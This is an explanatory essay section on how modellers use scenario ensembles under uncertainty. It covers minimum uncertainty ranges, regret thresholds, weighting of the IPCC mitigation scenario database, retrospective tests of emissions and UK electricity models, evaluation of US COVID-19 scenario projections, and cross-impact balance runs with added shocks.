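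David Stainforth and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the spread of an ensemble of climate models gives a minimum range of uncertainty. Nobody should dismiss an outcome inside the range without a reason, but outcomes outside it remain possible. If the town's runs give between 2 and 60 shortage days a year, the council has to take 60 seriously and still can't rule out 80. *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), from the Dutch environmental planning agency PBL, argues that the lower and upper bounds of the national climate scenarios both remain possible, and treats them as the range of potential outcomes. Stainforth's argument supports taking both bounds seriously, but not treating them as the limits of what could happen.

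A minimum range can depend on one odd run. If the 60 days came from a combination of rainfall and demand that could never occur, the town might build too much. However, anyone who can explain why the combination is impossible may discard the run. Ranges from ensembles of different sizes are harder to compare, because larger ensembles usually include more extreme results.

### Asking for a probability last

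In robust decision making, the method of Lempert and colleagues, analysts use shares of runs to compare plans and to find where a plan fails. Only then do they ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice. In the five scenarios used earlier to compare the rationing rule with the pipeline, the rule had a regret of 36 shortage days in the dry scenario, and the pipeline had an average regret of 6.5 days in the other four. If *p* is the probability of a future like the dry one, the plans have the same expected regret when

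36*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.15. The council now has to decide only whether such a future is more or less likely than about 15%. Members whose estimates range from 25% to 50% can all vote for the pipeline.

The threshold still depends on the sample. If the engineers had included drier futures, in which the rule's regret averaged 50 days, the threshold would have been 11.5%. Comparing plans by the share of scenarios they pass also treats all runs as equally likely, and on the Po this ranked first a levee option that lost under all 15 more definite beliefs. Defenders can answer that analysts publish the threshold together with the ranges behind it, so an objector can see which number to dispute. If the council's estimates fall on both sides of 15%, the council will know what it disagrees about but will not have settled it.

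### The climate panel's database as a sample

In all the examples so far, somebody chose the runs for a purpose. The scenarios behind the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions instead came from research teams that volunteered work they had published to answer other questions. The teams submitted 2,304 global scenarios, of which 1,202 passed the panel's checks and received a warming estimate. Two-thirds of these came from four models, and almost half came from a single study.

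The panel's summary for policymakers reports medians and percentile ranges from this collection. Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, recalculated 27 of the medians after removing one model or one study at a time, concentrating on the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. In these scenarios, the median cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 is 43%, a figure that governments wrote into the plan from the 2022 climate summit. It would be 50% without the REMIND model, which supplied 41 of the 97. Removing REMIND would also lower the median cut in coal use by 2050 from 95% to 83%, because REMIND reaches the same temperature with less coal and more oil than other models do. For 16 of the 27 findings, the published median is closer to REMIND's than to the median of the other models combined.

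Giving each study or each model the same total weight seems an obvious remedy, but the two corrections can move a median in opposite directions. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, propose a more flexible one:

weight = *R* × *Q* / *D*.

*R* measures how relevant a scenario is to the question and *Q* measures its quality, both from 0 to 1. *D* is 1 or more and rises when a scenario closely resembles others in its emissions, economy, energy use and methods of cutting emissions, so near-copies count for less. The table shows how the corrections change the median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero in the 97 scenarios.

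| Treatment of the 97 scenarios | Median net-zero year |
|---|---|
| Every scenario counts equally (the published figure) | 2098 |
| Every study counts equally | 2085 |
| Every model counts equally | after 2100 |
| Similar scenarios count less (Beath and colleagues) | 2088 |
| Without ENGAGE, the study with the most scenarios | 2084 |
| Without REMIND, the model with the most scenarios | after 2100 |

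The median net-zero year moves so much because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century. The median scenario is the 49th to do so, so if a few fewer reached net zero, the median would fall after 2100. Many of the 25 ENGAGE scenarios miss net zero by design. Among the 50 that reach it, the method of Beath and colleagues moves the median only from 2071 to 2068. The net-zero year for carbon dioxide alone hardly changes.

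Sognnaes and Peters explain why no weighting of scenarios is clearly correct. A pollster can give young people more weight when a sample has too few of them, because the census records how many there are. Nobody has a census of scenarios, or knows whether it should include every plausible future or only the published ones. Research teams also use scenarios to answer different questions. One team may ask what happens if solar power keeps getting cheaper, and another what it costs to avoid any overshoot, so the spread of their results does not measure uncertainty about a single answer. Climate scientists can weight climate models by how well they reproduce past observations, but economic modellers have no agreed equivalent test.

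Beath and colleagues accept much of this. Their weights depend on expert judgement, and they warn that a scenario can get a high weight because it is unusual for bad reasons, and that people could choose weights to suit a message they prefer. Weighting also can't represent a scenario that nobody submitted. They still think weighting is better than equal counting, which is itself a choice of weights. Sognnaes and Peters would rather the panel reported full ranges and explained how the results depend on assumptions. Their caution seems justified for the net-zero year, since three defensible weightings give 2085, 2088 and some time after 2100.

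### Wrong scenarios and wrong models

Comparing an ensemble with what happened is a harder test, but an ensemble can miss the actual outcome for two reasons. The engineers may not have run the settings that would have produced it, for example if they sampled leakage only from 10% to 30% and it reached 35%. Or the simulation may be unable to produce it at any setting, for example if an algal bloom, which the simulation leaves out, closes the water intake. Researchers can often tell which happened by running the simulation with the actual parameter values and checking whether it reproduces the outcome.

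Comparing a share of runs with what actually happened rarely tests whether the share is an accurate probability, because there is only one real outcome to compare it with. A meteorologist, by contrast, can check forecasts of a 20% chance of rain by counting how often it rains after a few hundred of them.

### Emissions and solar power

Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, compared four generations of IPCC scenarios, starting with the 1990 set, with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. They used long-term average growth rates because the scenarios describe trends over decades and leave out short-term swings. Emissions grew by about 1.7% a year, close to the medium scenarios in each generation.

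Comparisons over shorter periods had given different answers. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and in 2007 critics argued that they were outpacing most of the scenarios that relied heavily on fossil fuels. Growth slowed after 2012. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, find the highest scenarios increasingly unlikely if emissions stay near the middle of the scenario range, but defend using a wide range of scenarios because growth has changed pace before.

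The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four generations cover overlapping years, which makes them closer to one test than to four, and because Detlef van Vuuren, who took part in both studies, had helped to build the later scenarios. Countries outside the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, followed the rapid-growth scenarios, while OECD countries followed the sustainability scenarios. The global total therefore ended up near the middle although neither group followed a middle course.

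The scenarios matched total emissions better than they matched renewable and nuclear energy. According to CICERO's *How has climate policy and technology affected the transformation*, solar and wind power grew unexpectedly fast while carbon capture fell short of expectations, and modellers had to recalibrate. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* found that scenarios without specific climate policies moved lower with each generation, as low-carbon technology became cheaper and expectations of economic growth fell. The top of the range has now also fallen, from 4.6–4.9 °C of warming in 2100 in the previous three rounds to 3.3 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

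These comparisons do not show which kind of failure the solar error was. If the modellers had entered the prices that solar panels later reached, their models might have projected far more solar power, and the error would then be a failure of choice. But a built-in limit on how fast a technology can spread might have held solar back at any price. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the old models with the actual prices and policies.

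### Electricity in the United Kingdom, 1990–2014

Trutnevyte ran that kind of test on a different question in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2016). Many energy planners use models that find the cheapest way to meet a country's demand. Trutnevyte built one for the UK's electricity from 1990 to 2014 and gave it the actual fuel prices, investment costs and demand, as far as records allowed. Any large gap between the model's results and what happened would therefore come mostly from the model.

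Over the whole period, the real system cost 16% more than the model's cheapest one, with future costs discounted at 3.5% a year. To allow for errors in the records, Trutnevyte repeated the comparison with 500 random variations of costs, demand and technology. The gap ranged from 13% to 23%, or 9% to 17% at a discount rate of 8%. No combination of prices and demand within the sampled ranges closed the gap, so it was a failure of the model.

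The model's differences from history can be explained. In the 1990s British companies rushed to build gas-fired power stations, partly because the government and the regulator wanted new competitors in a market dominated by coal. The model built more coal and nuclear plants instead, because its calculation included the rise in gas prices after 2000, which investors could not have foreseen. It also left out climate policy, so it built none of the costlier renewables that the UK added after 2005.

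Trutnevyte then generated 500 random systems for each variation, allowing them to cost up to 23% more than the cheapest (17% at the higher discount rate). The real system's costs and emissions fell within their spread, whereas the cheapest systems alone did not match its costs and only sometimes matched its emissions. This result was partly guaranteed, because Trutnevyte took the 23% from the measured gap. A planner in 1990 would have had to guess the limit, and at the lower discount rate a guess of 10% would have left the real system outside the spread.

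The capacity of a single source, such as coal, gas or nuclear, could also differ by 10 to 40 gigawatts between near-cheapest systems, and Trutnevyte writes that one sampled scenario would match history only by luck. The shares of runs mean even less here than for the town, because the sampling technique favours systems at the edges of the permitted space, and so a large share of the sampled systems cost exactly the maximum allowed. Trutnevyte recommends using such an ensemble to find the smallest and largest plausible role for each technology.

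Other UK scenarios were wrong about how people would use energy. According to an article in New Energy World, they projected breakthroughs in transport and heating that never came, and tended to leave out home insulation and public transport. UK transport still gets 92% of its energy from oil.

### Fourteen rounds of COVID-19 projections

Epidemics unfold fast enough for researchers to test probabilities repeatedly. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In almost every round, the organisers picked two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and gave each two levels. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under all four combinations, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

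The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave probabilities within each scenario but none for the scenarios themselves, a compromise between Schneider and his critics. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) therefore checked the organisers' assumptions and the teams' models separately.

Howerton and colleagues could compare 19 of the assumptions with later data, and in 14 the actual value lay between the two chosen levels for most of the period. The larger problem was variants that no scenario had included, which invalidated the assumptions of 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projections. The organisers withheld another round because Omicron appeared before they could release it. These failures came mainly from the choice of scenarios, since the teams could model a new variant once someone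 described it. After Omicron, the organisers reserved one of the two uncertainties for a hypothetical variant that escapes immunity, and Howerton and colleagues judged that those later rounds stayed valid throughout.

Howerton and colleagues tested the models using only the weeks before an unexpected variant took over and only the scenarios closest to what happened. Each projection came with a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time if its scenario were exactly right. The hub's combined ranges contained the outcome only 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. A typical single team's ranges contained it 40% to 42% of the time.

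Combining the teams' projections helped because the hub averaged their probabilities, after dropping the highest and lowest values, and so preserved most of the disagreement between teams. If one team expects 100 to 200 deaths and another expects 500 to 600, averaging the ends of their ranges would give 300 to 400, which neither team believes. The hub's combination ranked first or second in 29 of 42 comparisons.

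In the rounds before the Delta wave of 2021, the projections missed the timing and size of the wave, even though their assumptions about Delta's transmissibility were consistent with most later estimates. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in people's behaviour, neither of which the organisers had varied. In a later round they did vary how fast immunity fades, at levels that agreed with later research, but the projections were still poor. Models with the same average duration of protection gave very different results depending on how that protection declined.

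Sorting failures this way has limits. If the scenarios judged closest to reality really were the closest and the models were sound, their projections should have been the most accurate, but they were in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with worse assumptions did as well or better, probably because two errors cancelled. Accuracy may also be the wrong standard for some uses. The hub's projections informed the American decision in 2022 to offer updated boosters widely, which depended on the difference between scenarios with and without boosters. That difference can be right even if both projections are too high, but Howerton and colleagues did not test whether it was.

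### Adding disruptions on purpose

Planners can also build surprises into the ensemble. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) does this with cross-impact balance, the method described earlier that adds up how drivers influence one another. Its example models a society's path towards low emissions using 15 drivers with three states each. In every period, the program moves the drivers step by step towards the states favoured by the other drivers' influences, while random shocks disturb those influences.

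Ross made 500 runs for each of four setups. One had only ordinary shocks, and another had an extra-strong shock in 2030. A third compared three versions of the influences, each with its own size of shock. The fourth drew the influences at random around their estimated values, with a spread that widened over time. In the setup with the extra-strong shock, 43% of periods ended before the drivers had settled into a consistent combination. Keeping only consistent combinations would have discarded these unsettled periods, although real societies may spend years in them.

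Runs that ended in high emissions appeared almost only where Ross had drawn the influences at random, and there they made up 14 of 500 runs, or 2.8%. Ross states that such shares are frequencies among runs, not probabilities of scenarios. A standard calculation gives a 99% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.4%, but this accounts only for chance in drawing the runs. The estimated influences came from panels of experts simulated by AI, and Ross calls many other settings conventional or illustrative. A wider spread around the estimates could have given a different share.

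The 14 runs do show that high emissions are compatible with the uncertainty in the estimates, which an analyst using only the central values would probably have missed. Random influences can therefore help prevent failures in choosing scenarios, but not failures of the model, because a driver missing from the 15 can't affect any run, just as Polyscene could not produce events missing from its list.
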